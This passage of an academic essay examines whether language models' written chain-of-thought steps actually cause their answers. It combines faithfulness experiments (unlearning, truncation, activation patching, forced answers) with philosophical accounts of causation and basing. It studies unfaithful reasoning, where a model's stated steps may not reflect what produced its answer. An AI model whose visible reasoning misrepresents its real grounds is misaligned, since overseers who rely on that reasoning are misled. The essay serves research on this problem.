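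On a set of logic questions, removing the shared features had 96% of the effect of removing all active features in Qwen3-8B, and 90% in Qwen3-1.7B. Removing an equal number of other active features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap between the two sets barely predicted the effect of removing the shared features, so finding similar internal activity is not a good substitute for an intervention.

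Wang and colleagues treat a large effect as a sign that the chain is faithful, but it is weak evidence that the steps produced anything, because the direct run contains no steps. The question could activate the same concepts in both runs, a common-cause arrangement (*S* ← *Q* → *A*). They found a similarly large effect when they removed shared features from the run with a chain, but they did this at the answer position, where the features could have come from either the question or the steps.

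Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, removed the content of a step from the model's parameters. Suppose a model writes that copper conducts electricity before choosing a copper wire as its answer. They would briefly train the model to assign lower probability to the content words of that sentence, then ask the question again without letting it write any steps. If the answer changes, the model was presumably using the knowledge the sentence expressed. The training left most other abilities intact, and answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same at least 94% of the time.

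Across four models and four sets of questions, unlearning at least one step changed between 22% and 71% of answers. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text did. For Llama 3 8B on elementary science questions, for example, unlearning changed 44% of answers and mistakes changed 18%. Tutek and colleagues conclude that textual tests may underestimate how faithful chains are, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that they overestimate it.

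These conclusions are about different things, because unlearning tests whether the answer depends on what a step expresses, while patching and text edits test whether it depends on the step the model wrote. Tutek and colleagues used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, so it did not need to write the steps. If someone corrupts a sentence about copper, such a model can still recall the fact and keep its answer, but unlearning removes that fact. The lookup problems use invented names, so the model has nothing to recall, though it could still look up the original fact in the prompt.

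An answer can also change after unlearning because the unlearned step stated it outright. Training a model to give that sentence a low probability may make the answer itself less likely. If the answer doesn't change, Tutek and colleagues see three possibilities: the unlearning failed to remove the knowledge the model was using, the model had another valid route to the same answer, or the stated step played no part. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound.

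## When the answer had more than one cause

If a model keeps its answer after an experimenter deletes its steps, the steps may still have produced the original answer, because a second cause may have been enough by itself. Philosophers of causation distinguish two ways this can happen.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre. The table would stay up if either the centre leg or the four corner legs were removed, even though the legs are clearly holding it up. This is *overdetermination*, in which two causes are both at work and either alone would have been enough. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, discuss two people, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a window. If causation were just counterfactual dependence,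 neither throw would have caused the window to break.

In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect, and a back-up would have produced it otherwise. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer, 2021) describes a trainee assassin who kills a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee fails. The trainee, not the supervisor, caused the death, although the victim would have died anyway.

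The philosopher David Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how he dealt with preemption by tracing the events between cause and effect. Suppose two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. Once the bullet is in the air, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. No such chain leads back to the second assassin. Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test for theories of causation, because people don't have clear judgments about it.

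### Basing a belief on one of several causes

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, defines basing in a way that allows for overdetermination. He takes three notions from the philosopher James Woodward:

- *X* is a *direct cause* of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while all the other variables stay fixed at some set of values.
- The *redundancy range* concerns variables that are not on a given causal path from *X* to *Y*. Their values are within this range if setting them to those values, with *X* as it actually was, would leave *Y* as it actually was.
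- *X* is an *actual cause* of *Y* if changing *X* would change *Y* when the other direct causes of *Y*, those off the path, stay fixed at some values within their redundancy range.

McCain illustrates the difference between actual and direct causes with a fire. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but the device malfunctions. A short circuit in the wiring then produces a spark, which starts a fire. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire but not a direct one, because it causes the fire only through the spark. The device is a direct cause in Woodward's sense, since it could have started the fire without a spark from the wiring, but it isn't an actual cause because it didn't work.

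On McCain's account, a person bases a belief on a set of reasons if three conditions hold:

1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of the belief.
3. The reasons are enough together, so that the person would still hold the belief if every other direct cause were absent.

In one of McCain's cases, Sally has a good reason to believe something and also badly wants it to be true. Either one would have been enough to make her believe it. A simple counterfactual account implies that her reason didn't cause the belief, since she would have believed it without the reason. On McCain's account, she does believe it for that reason. He thinks this result is correct, and that it matters because many ordinary beliefs probably have a disreputable second cause.

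### A small model of recall and steps

The same definitions apply to a model that can reach an answer in two ways. Let *S* = 1 if the written steps deliver the answer D, and *R* = 1 if the model can get D without them. "Recall" will serve as a name for *R*, though it also covers cases in which the model does the multiplication internally. The model answers D (*A* = 1) if either route delivers it:

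*A* = max(*R*, *S*)

| Recall (*R*) | Steps (*S*) | Answer (*A*) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The original run |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The experimenter removes the steps |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The experimenter blocks recall |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The experimenter does both |

Truncation compares the first two rows and finds no difference. To test whether *S* is an actual cause, we can hold *R* at 0, which is within its redundancy range because the third row still has *A* = 1. Removing the steps then takes us from the third row to the fourth, and *A* changes from 1 to 0. *S* is therefore an actual cause that truncation misses. It is also a direct cause and is enough without *R*, so it meets all three of McCain's conditions, as does *R* by the same reasoning.

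The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* reaches this result with a stricter definition, based on a proposal by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. This definition allows other variables to be fixed only at their actual values. *S* then counts as a cause because it belongs to {*R*, *S*}, the smallest set of variables that would have to change for *A* to change.

Preemption requires another equation. Suppose the model works the answer out internally only when the text doesn't supply it. *R* now records whether the internal route actually delivers the answer, and it depends on the steps:

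*R* = 1 − *S*

In the original run, the steps were present (*S* = 1), recall was inactive (*R* = 0), and the model gave the answer (*A* = 1). Removing the steps activates recall, which produces the same answer. If we remove the steps while holding *R* at its actual value of 0, the model no longer gives that answer, so the steps produced it in the original run and recall was only a backup.

The opposite kind of preemption is also possible. Recall may settle the answer, so that the model never uses the steps it has written. To represent this, we have to distinguish the steps' being there from the model's using them. Let *U* = 1 if the model takes its answer from the steps, and let *R* again mean that recall is available:

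*U* = *S*(1 − *R*), *A* = max(*R*, *U*)

With recall available, *U* = 0 and the steps have no effect on the answer. But these equations give the same values of *A* as the table above, so an experimenter who only removes the steps, blocks recall or does both can't tell this arrangement from overdetermination. Such experiments show that the steps could have produced the answer, without establishing whether they did.

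Woodward's definition of an actual cause, as McCain states it, also gives the wrong result here. It counts *S* as an actual cause because *R* = 0 is still within its redundancy range. McCain's first condition prevents this mistake from affecting basing, because *S* can influence *A* only through *U* and so isn't a direct cause. *U* is a direct cause but not an actual one. Halpern's definition excludes *S* without needing McCain's first condition.

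An experimenter can find out which arrangement holds only by looking at what happens between the steps and the answer, as Lewis did with the bullet. Activation patching can help by altering the model's record of a step at the point where later tokens read it, while recall is still available. If the answer switches to the one the altered step implies, the model was probably using its steps.

Corrupting the text can give similar evidence. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models answer subquestions first, the final answers were much more sensitive to corruption but hardly more sensitive to truncation. We would expect this from a model that could answer without the subanswers but was using them anyway.

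*Representation in large language models* notes that this kind of redundancy is ubiquitous in neural networks. Every use of an interventionist theory of causation has to deal with redundancy, the paper adds, so it is not an objection specific to experiments on models.

The remedy in that 2025 paper is to develop suitable control conditions. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers have already found preemption in language models, where disabling one component causes another to take over. Simultaneous overdetermination had not been demonstrated when he wrote. He thinks causes in a network usually add to each other, so removing one would have a small effect that could be detected by measuring probabilities. He recommends intervening on several components together, and switching a possible cause on where it was absent as well as off where it was present.

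### Early steps and the final answer

McCain's first condition has the surprising consequence that basing is not transitive. Suppose Sally believes *p* and that *p* implies *q*, so she infers *q*. She also believes that *q* implies *t*, so she infers *t*. Her belief in *p* can affect her belief in *t* only through her belief in *q*, so it isn't a direct cause, and on this account she doesn't base her belief in *t* on it. McCain replies that the justification for *t* still depends on *p*, because *q* is one of Sally's reasons for *t* and *p* is one of her reasons for *q*.

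On McCain's account, the 24% in the Huhulian chain would be a basis for the 7.2%, and the 7.2% a basis for choosing D, but the 24% would not be a basis for choosing D. This fits the earlier point that an early step in good reasoning can have almost no direct effect on the answer. To test whether a model used an early step as a premise, an experimenter should change that step and look first for a change in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether McCain's account gets a person's reasons right, and describes a rival account by Marshall Swain that also counts the earlier reasons in a chain. The disagreement matters little for whether the model reasoned, since both accounts allow the early step to be a basis for the next one.

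The answer may also not depend counterfactually on the first step in a chain, even if each step depends on the one before. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because they ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. A planted error that the model corrects can work in the same way. The answer depends on the correction and the correction depends on the error, but the model would have given the same answer without the error.

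### Why larger models seem to need their steps less

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often the answer after a chain of thought differed from the answer without one. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other size on six (all except AQuA and LogiQA). Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from a chain, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models couldn't yet make use of one.

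Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern in addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Larger models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought more often, and models of a given size did so more often on easier sums. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful chains on a given task.

One interpretation is that larger models reason less through their written steps. Another is that they have a second way to reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues suggest this themselves when they say that a model may be able to predict the answer confidently without a chain. Their measure can't distinguish between these interpretations. In terms of the small model above, it shows how often *R* = 1, but not whether the steps also contributed to the answer.

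High accuracy alone can keep the rate of changed answers low. The 175-billion-parameter model was right on 96% of ARC Easy questions both with and without a chain, so the chain could have changed at most about 8% of answers, whatever role the steps played. This limit did not apply to the algebra task, where the model was much less accurate.

The addition results fit the second-route interpretation well. A model might be able to add 264 and 964 internally but not sixteen numbers, so its answers would depend more on the steps for the longer sum. But someone who favours the first interpretation could say that the model ignores its steps whenever it doesn't need them, as a person might write out the working for an easy sum without looking at it. This is the case where recall preempts the steps. A model with a second route may therefore be using its steps or ignoring them.

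Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of openly available models. Among the Llama 2 models, larger ones again changed their answers less. Some of the smallest models in another family, Pythia DPO, also usually gave the same answer with and without a chain, but largely because they preferred a particular option letter, which has nothing to do with recall or reasoning.

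To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the rate of matching answers by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74), which they took as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness. But part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that always answers A will match every time in both tests and score 1. An accurate model will choose the correct option wherever it appears, so with four options it will choose the same letter only about a quarter of the time. If its answers with and without a chain match 90% of the time, it will score about 3.6.

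Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may already have the information they write in their steps stored in their parameters, and may use it even when they don't write it out. They propose editing that stored knowledge to see whether the answer changes. Tutek and colleagues later did something close to this by making models unlearn steps.

A model's size also seems to be only weakly related to how accurately its steps describe its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relation across 12 models between the number of parameters active for each token and faithfulness as judged by another model (*R*² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters differed in faithfulness by about 25 percentage points. Faithfulness in this sense is a different property from dependence, so the result doesn't contradict Lanham and colleagues. But it is evidence against treating their size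 trend as a trend in faithfulness.

### Closing the second route

If larger models depend less on their steps only because they have a second route to the answer, the difference should disappear when an experimenter closes that route. One way to close it is to use invented facts, as in the invented-name lookup problems. On those problems, the larger of the two models followed altered steps more often, which fits the second-route interpretation, but a proper test would cover a wide range of model sizes.

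Invented facts don't prevent internal calculation, so the problem also has to be too long for the model to solve without written steps. That length will differ between models, because larger ones can do more internally. Even then, the test only shows how a model uses its steps when it has no alternative. Its answers might still not depend on them when it can use recall instead.

### Measuring what a model can do without steps

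Another approach is to leave the second route open and measure how often it works. This requires an answer that the model gives without written steps, which is hard to get. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the condition meant to have none.

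Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. They tested 29 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, and on both sets 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. A judge model found a reasoning step in about two-thirds of these long answers, but in no more than 1% of the short ones.

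These hidden steps improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave long requested answers, those answers were right 38% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 18% of the time, and answers given after an ordinary reasoning chain were right 47% of the time.

Requested answers can be misleading, as they were for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested. With its built-in reasoning mode switched off, it still gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The model was writing steps in both of the conditions behind the 2.7-point gain, but someone who saw only that figure might think it had another way of reaching answers that made the steps almost unnecessary.

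This can distort comparisons between stronger and weaker models. On GSM8K, models that were more accurate without a chain gained less from one when Ariel and colleagues used requested answers, but gained more when they used forced answers. Larger models also weren't always more likely to write unrequested steps. On the same questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave long answers 41% of the time and one with 8 billion 27% of the time, but the largest Mistral model, with 675 billion, never did.

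Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice results largely avoid this problem, because they supplied the start of the answer and read the probabilities of the option letters. Their large model could reach many answers without writing steps. But forcing an answer introduces other distortions, as the truncation experiments showed, and Ariel and colleagues accept that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of reasoning. They also report that three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models. Researchers can force an answer from those models only if the developer's interface lets them start the reply.

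Where forced answers are available, an experimenter could sort each model's questions by whether its forced answer was right, then alter the steps and count how often the model switched to the answer they now implied. If large and small models switched equally often on questions they couldn't answer directly, direct answering would explain most of the difference between them. The questions they could answer directly would show whether a model still follows its steps when it could answer without them. The altered steps would have to contain errors that the model couldn't detect from the question, because larger models may also be better at correcting mistakes.

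## When the answer depends on a step in the wrong way

If an experimenter blocks every other route to an answer and the answer still depends on a stated step, then the step helped cause the answer, and the transition from step to answer meets the causal condition. The transition may still not be reasoning, because one belief can cause another without being a reason for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Alvin Plantinga. He sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. This rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. He wouldn't have believed this if he hadn't believed that he saw Sylvia, so the second belief depends on the first. But seeing Sylvia isn't his reason for thinking that his leg hurts. Philosophers call a route like this a *deviant causal chain*. It is hard to say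 what makes a chain deviant without simply defining it as the kind that doesn't produce basing. A direct chain can also go wrong, as in Boghossian's example of a depressive whose thought about fun leads straight to a thought about suffering.

Some experimental results on models are useful test cases for the several repairs philosophers have proposed to the causal condition. Small models often copied a wrong last line, even after correct steps. Some larger models solved more equations when meaningless dots followed the question. In lookup problems with invented names, one model usually switched to the answer that an altered name implied. The answers depended on the text in all these experiments, but only the lookup result looks much like reasoning.

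### Requiring a direct cause

McCain requires a reason to be a direct cause of the belief. If we hold the scalding fixed, changing Plantinga's belief about Sylvia makes no difference to his belief that his leg hurts, so the first belief isn't a basis for the second. McCain also considers a chain that stays within the mind. Sally has good reasons for a belief, but they only make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought produces the belief. Her reasons aren't direct causes either. McCain allows the route from reason to belief to run through her neurons in a strange way, as long as no other mental state comes between them.

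An example in Turri's *Believing For a Reason* shows the problem with that tolerance. A few of Wilt's neurons malfunction, so that his belief that the lettuce has wilted causes him, with no other mental state in between, to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The lettuce clearly isn't his reason. McCain can reply that wilted lettuce doesn't support any view about football, so it was never a candidate. But a glitch could also connect a premise to a conclusion that it does support, in someone who doesn't see the connection. McCain could then add recognition of the connection to the person's reasons, as he does in one version of an example about modus ponens (inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*"). But then recognition is what excludes such glitches, which directness was supposed to do.

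Requiring a step to cause the answer directly does little to distinguish the machine cases. A copied last line directly causes the answer. So do the dots, because removing them while keeping the question fixed changes some answers. McCain would exclude the dots because they can't justify anything, but this restricts what can be a reason, not how a reason must cause a belief.

Flowerree argues in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* that evidence is never a direct cause of belief. Evidence makes a conclusion seem true to someone, who is disposed to believe what seems true. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief, so on McCain's account nobody would base a belief on evidence. McCain could leave the seeming out of his set of variables, since he lets our purposes determine which variables to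 include. But he wants the set to include the mental states that bear on whether a belief is justified, and a seeming is an obvious candidate.

The same problem arises in a model. Every step affects the answer through values in the model's layers, and an experimenter who held enough of those values fixed would find that no step was a direct cause. Anyone using McCain's repair therefore has to choose the variables in advance. The natural choice is the question, the stated steps and the answer. The experimenter then changes one step at a time, keeps the others as they were, and looks for an effect on the next step.

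Flowerree's other objection is that a belief can meet McCain's conditions and still be unjustified, because it rests on unjustified beliefs. For example, lightning strikes Ann and causes her to believe that there is a lottery ticket at her feet and that, if there is, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She infers that the lottery is rigged. McCain could require the premises to be well founded too, but Flowerree replies that this explains justified belief in terms of other justified beliefs and starts a regress. The objection is a problem for a theory of justification but matters less for a theory of reasoning, because Ann did infer her conclusion. A model that multiplies a figure it got wrong earlier is also inferring.

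Flowerree's example of Chet is more relevant to experiments. Chet reads a job application from Trayvon and concludes that it is weak. It is, and its weaknesses cause his belief. But he would have judged the same file differently if the name had suggested a white applicant. His bias affects how he interprets the evidence but isn't one of his premises, so we can detect it only by asking how he would have judged other files. A single edit to a chain of thought could miss this kind of influence. An experimenter who finds that an answer changes to match an altered figure should also alter details that ought to be irrelevant, such as a name, and check that the answer stays the same.

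### Requiring a habit of thought

Turri draws on the difference between happening because of a disposition and manifesting it. When a glass falls and breaks, its breaking manifests its fragility. If someone catches a falling carafe because glass is fragile, the carafe survives because of its fragility, but its survival doesn't manifest that fragility. Turri proposes that someone holds a belief for a reason exactly when the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests at least one of that person's *cognitive traits*. These are habits of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people tell you. They include bad habits of inference, so the account allows for bad reasoning.

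In Plantinga's example, one link in the chain manifests a habit, because pain normally leads him to believe that he is in pain. But the whole chain from Sylvia to the belief about his leg manifests no habit, because he doesn't generally take her presence as a sign that his leg hurts. Wilt's belief about football results from a random quirk, so it fails the test too.

Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, describes a deviant causal chain that is also a habit. Whenever Joe believes he is late for class, he runs, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. He is therefore reliably disposed to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late, but being late isn't his reason for believing it. Turri might reply that this disposition isn't a cognitive one, because it works through Joe's legs. Ye thinks this would also rule out ordinary inference, which works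 through physical events in the brain. But the two cases seem different, because brain activity is how Joe's thinking happens, while running is a further event that he notices. Turri also has a better reply. He describes the habit missing from Plantinga's example as one of trusting that one thing *indicates* another, and Joe has no habit of treating lateness as a sign that he is running. But this reply makes the account rely on something close to a belief about support.

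Turri suggests extending the idea to systems in general, which would include models. If a faulty coffee machine catches fire and the heat brews a perfect pot by luck, the machine gets no credit, because the coffee doesn't manifest the features that normally let the machine make coffee. This version tests whether a system produced a result in its normal way, but not which input the result rests on. A model that solves an equation with the help of dots may well manifest its ability to solve equations, but it doesn't follow that the dots were its reason. The narrower condition handles this case better, because the same dots can precede any answer and so can't be a sign of a particular one.

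Copying the last line probably counts as a habit, and it resembles trusting what someone has told you. The answer would then depend on the last line rather than the arithmetic above it. Switching to the answer that an altered premise implies also counts if the habit is general. An experimenter could check this by repeating the lookup test with other subjects, wordings and kinds of problem, since a quirk of one format shouldn't carry over to the rest.

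### Requiring a belief about support

Ye thinks that other repairs concentrate on how a reason leads to a belief when they should ask why it does. On Ye's account, you base a belief on a reason if the reason causes the belief and does so because you believe that the reason supports it. Clicking a mouse moves a cursor only because engineers built the computer that way. Similarly, a premise can trigger a conclusion because you believe that the premise supports it. Plantinga doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia supports the conclusion that his leg hurts, so he doesn't base his belief about his leg on his belief that he sees her.

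Ye rejects a simpler account, on which the reason and the belief that it supports the conclusion together cause the conclusion. In Ye's counterexample, you think that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that you are perspiring. These two thoughts excite you, the excitement makes you perspire, and you notice that you are perspiring. Both thoughts helped cause your belief, but you didn't infer it from them.

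A similar case seems to defeat Ye's account. Suppose that believing heat is evidence of perspiration has made you anxious about heat. Now the thought that a room is hot always makes you perspire, and you notice that you are perspiring. Your belief about support explains why the first thought leads to the second, as Ye requires, but you still haven't inferred anything. Ye would have to say in what way the belief about support must produce the second thought, so the original problem recurs for that belief.

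The account is also demanding, much like Boghossian's taking condition. Ye makes it less demanding by allowing the belief to be unspoken, or to be just an awareness that one thing supports another. But Ye accepts that a two-year-old without this awareness might not properly base beliefs on experience.

Ye's condition excludes the dots, since they state nothing that could support an answer. We can't apply it to the copied line or the altered premise until we know whether the model represents support and whether that representation makes the step affect the answer. An experimenter could look for internal values that track whether the model treats a step as supporting a conclusion, then change those values without changing the step. If the step stopped influencing the answer, that would be good evidence for something like the belief Ye describes. An easier test would be to add a note that the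 formula used in a step doesn't apply to the problem. The result would be weaker evidence, because the model might treat the note as another premise.

### Requiring a built-in rule

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, don't require any belief about support. They count a transition between two mental states as an inference if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are made of meaningful parts in a definite arrangement, as sentences are.
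2. The system has a built-in rule that takes it from states with the first arrangement to states with the second.
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the transition.

The system doesn't have to represent the rule it follows. This avoids a regress that Lewis Carroll pointed out, in which using any rule requires a further premise that states the rule. But the rule must be a logical one that ignores subject matter. A system that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" because someone had built it that way would be following a rule but not inferring.

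Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association, in which one thought brings up another because of past pairing. They describe an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people read a statement of the form "if *p* then *q*", and then *p* appeared too briefly for them to notice it. This made *q* easier to process. When *q* appeared briefly instead, *p* did not become easier to process. Associations tend to run both ways, so the result suggests that the participants' minds were responding to logical form. The depressive's first thought directly causes his second, but on this account he is only associating, because the structure of the first thought doesn't lead to the second.

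Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a built-in rule by what the system would do if nothing interfered, so rules that a model learns in training could qualify. This makes the condition hard to test, because a system can have a rule and seldom conform to it. They attribute such performance errors to interference from another system or from a level below psychology. Nobody has worked out which of a language model's mistakes belong to that lower level.

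The dots fail this condition because they have no logical structure. Copying probably fails too, even though repeating a statement is trivially valid. Logical form doesn't depend on position, but one of Garcia's models followed a wrong answer far more often when it came at the end of the text than when it was in a heading above the question. The altered premise does best, because with invented names the model can use only the arrangement of the sentence. A sharper test would keep the names and change the arrangement. If "the *r* of X is Y" becomes "the *r* of Y is X", a model that follows a rule should stop going from X to Y, while one that merely associates the two names may continue to do so.

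Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account may be too strict about arithmetic. They hold that going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that red things are coloured. Someone who gets from 24% of 30% to 7.2% by a practised routine may have no such linking thought, yet most people would say they had worked it out.

| Requirement | Copied last line | Meaningless dots | Altered premise | Further experiment |
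|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause (McCain) | Admits | Admits, unless dots can't be reasons | Admits for the next step | Change one step and hold the others fixed |
| Habit of thought (Turri) | Admits | Excludes | Admits if the habit is general | Repeat with other subjects and formats |
| Belief about support (Ye) | Undecided | Excludes | Undecided | Change the model's representation of support |
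| Built-in rule (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Probably excludes | Excludes | Admits if form drives the change | Rearrange the same names |

Whichever repair we prefer, it helps to add the predicted-answer criterion, which requires the answer to change to the one the altered premise supports. Dots can't meet it because they have no content to alter. A copied answer line meets it too easily, so the experimenter should remove that line first. Even a correct prediction isn't conclusive, since Ye's perspiring thinker also ends up with the belief that the first thought supports. But such an accident would be unlikely to produce the right answer for many altered premises.

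### Whether any amount of dependence would be enough

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that language models don't reason, which would make all these repairs irrelevant. Højer sums up the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way, and argues that models don't do this. Højer describes a language model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that takes a context and returns a probability for each possible continuation. Training adjusts the function to match the statistics of a body of text, and nothing in that objective enforces logic. Højer concludes that when the output looks logical, it reflects regularities in the data.

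Højer proposes two measures of how logical a model's outputs are. One is the largest difference, ε, between the model's probabilities before and after a change to the context that preserves its logic. The rewording tests measure something close to this. The other concerns a rule such as modus ponens. If the rule leads from *x* to *y*, the model should satisfy

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ close to zero. But even perfect scores, on Højer's view, would only show that the kernel is stable. Højer doesn't discuss counterfactual dependence, but the same argument would apply to it, since editing a step only compares the kernel's outputs for two contexts.

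However, calling something a Markov kernel doesn't specify how it works. A program that proves theorems by applying modus ponens and adding each result to a record of limited length is also a Markov kernel, and it has a logical mechanism. Training could produce a mechanism that follows a logical rule, even though it doesn't aim at logic, if following the rule helps the model predict text. Experiments on the model's internals can test whether this has happened. Activation patching is more informative here than text editing because it changes a stage of the computation while keeping the context the same.

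Good reasoners also score badly on Højer's second measure. If a context contains "*p*", "if *p* then *q*", "*r*" and "if *r* then *s*", modus ponens yields both *q* and *s*. A model can't give both a probability above one half as its next statement, so δ would be at least 0.5 however well the model reasoned.

Højer's argument also assumes that reasoning has to be logical, although a survey Højer quotes also recognises informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and experience. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject a similar assumption in their reply to Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because it would have to be rational to do so, and it isn't. Gottlieb and colleagues respond that bad inferences are still inferences. A teacher who finds a faulty inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. If they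 are right, a model's logical mistakes don't show that it can't reason.

But Gottlieb and colleagues go on to argue that if models think, they probably do so only by association. Their test is whether reasons can change a transition between thoughts. Someone who learns that bananas are really red stops inferring that a banana is yellow. An association doesn't respond to reasons this way. It weakens through *extinction*, when one thing keeps appearing without the other, or through *counterconditioning*, when it becomes linked with something good or bad. They classify further training on text as extinction and training on human ratings as counterconditioning.

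Ordinary conversation is the difficult case for Gottlieb and colleagues. A model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But a model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during a conversation. They think that acquiring a belief would require such a change, and that a model must believe something for it to be the model's own reason. They conclude that conversation at best adds no evidence that models infer.

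The weak point in this argument is the link between beliefs and weights. A model may store its lasting beliefs in its weights, but Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts, and a model could hold those in its activations. A person who can't form new long-term memories can still draw a conclusion from what a friend has just said. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched a model's internal record of a name without changing any weights, the model usually gave the answer that the new name implied.

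Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the patch changed the model's starting point but not the transition. Mere association would produce a different result too, since someone who associates a bell with food will think of something else on hearing a whistle. A better experiment would keep the premise and give the model a reason to stop drawing the conclusion. The experimenter could tell the model that it rained last night and that a roof now covers the streets. Suppose the model stops concluding that the streets are wet, but still concludes it when the roof is in another town. A reason would then have changed the transition at once, without repeated pairing. Gottlieb and colleagues might still say that this can't count while the weights are frozen. But they chose their test because it relies on observable behaviour, and this reply would decide the result before anyone observed the model.

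## What partial dependence means

Experiments on stated steps usually produce a number between complete dependence and none. That number is often an average and, like the area-over-the-curve score, can be the same for models that behave very differently. A number for a single step is also hard to interpret. If a step raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.8, the model may have reasoned from that step, done so only to some degree, or done so only some of the time.

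### Three models with the same average

For a single question, we can measure dependence as the fall in the probability of the original answer *a* when an experimenter alters the steps:

*d* = P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*)) − P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*′))

Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions with ten-step chains. They always give their original answers when the steps are intact, and each has an average *d* of 0.5.

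- The *split* model depends completely on its steps for 50 questions (*d* = 1) and not at all for the other 50 (*d* = 0).
- The *even* model has a *d* of 0.5 on every question, and each of the ten steps contributes 0.05.
- The *concentrated* model also has a *d* of 0.5 on every question, but a single step in each chain contributes all of it.

If the experimenter runs each altered chain once, about 50 answers will change for every model. Running each altered chain twice identifies the split model, because its two runs always agree on whether the answer changes, whereas the other models' runs agree on only about half the questions. Reading the answer probabilities for each question gives the same information without the extra runs. To distinguish the even model from the concentrated one, the experimenter has to alter one step at a time. The largest effect of any single step will be 0.05 in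 the even model and 0.5 in the concentrated one.

The experimenter should alter groups of steps as well as single steps, because steps can duplicate one another, as they did in Garcia's arithmetic solutions.

The split model may well reason through its steps on half the questions, but it doesn't reason partially on any of them. We can't tell from an average of 0.5 whether a model is split in this way.

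### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl, who introduced the "do" notation, also defined two probabilities that concern individual runs. Let *X* = 1 if the step is present and *Y* = 1 if the model answers D. Write *Y*₁ for the value *Y* would have with the step present, and *Y*₀ for its value without the step. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

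PN = P(*Y*₀ = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1)

PS = P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0)

PN is the share of runs with the step and answer D that would have ended differently without the step. PS is the share of runs with neither the step nor answer D that would have ended in D with the step added.

Suppose the probability that the model answers D is 0.8 with the step and 0.6 without it, and the step never turns a D into another answer. Out of 100 runs, 60 would give D either way, 20 would give D only with the step, and 20 would never give it. The probability of necessity (PN) is then 20/80, or 0.25, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 20/40, or 0.5.

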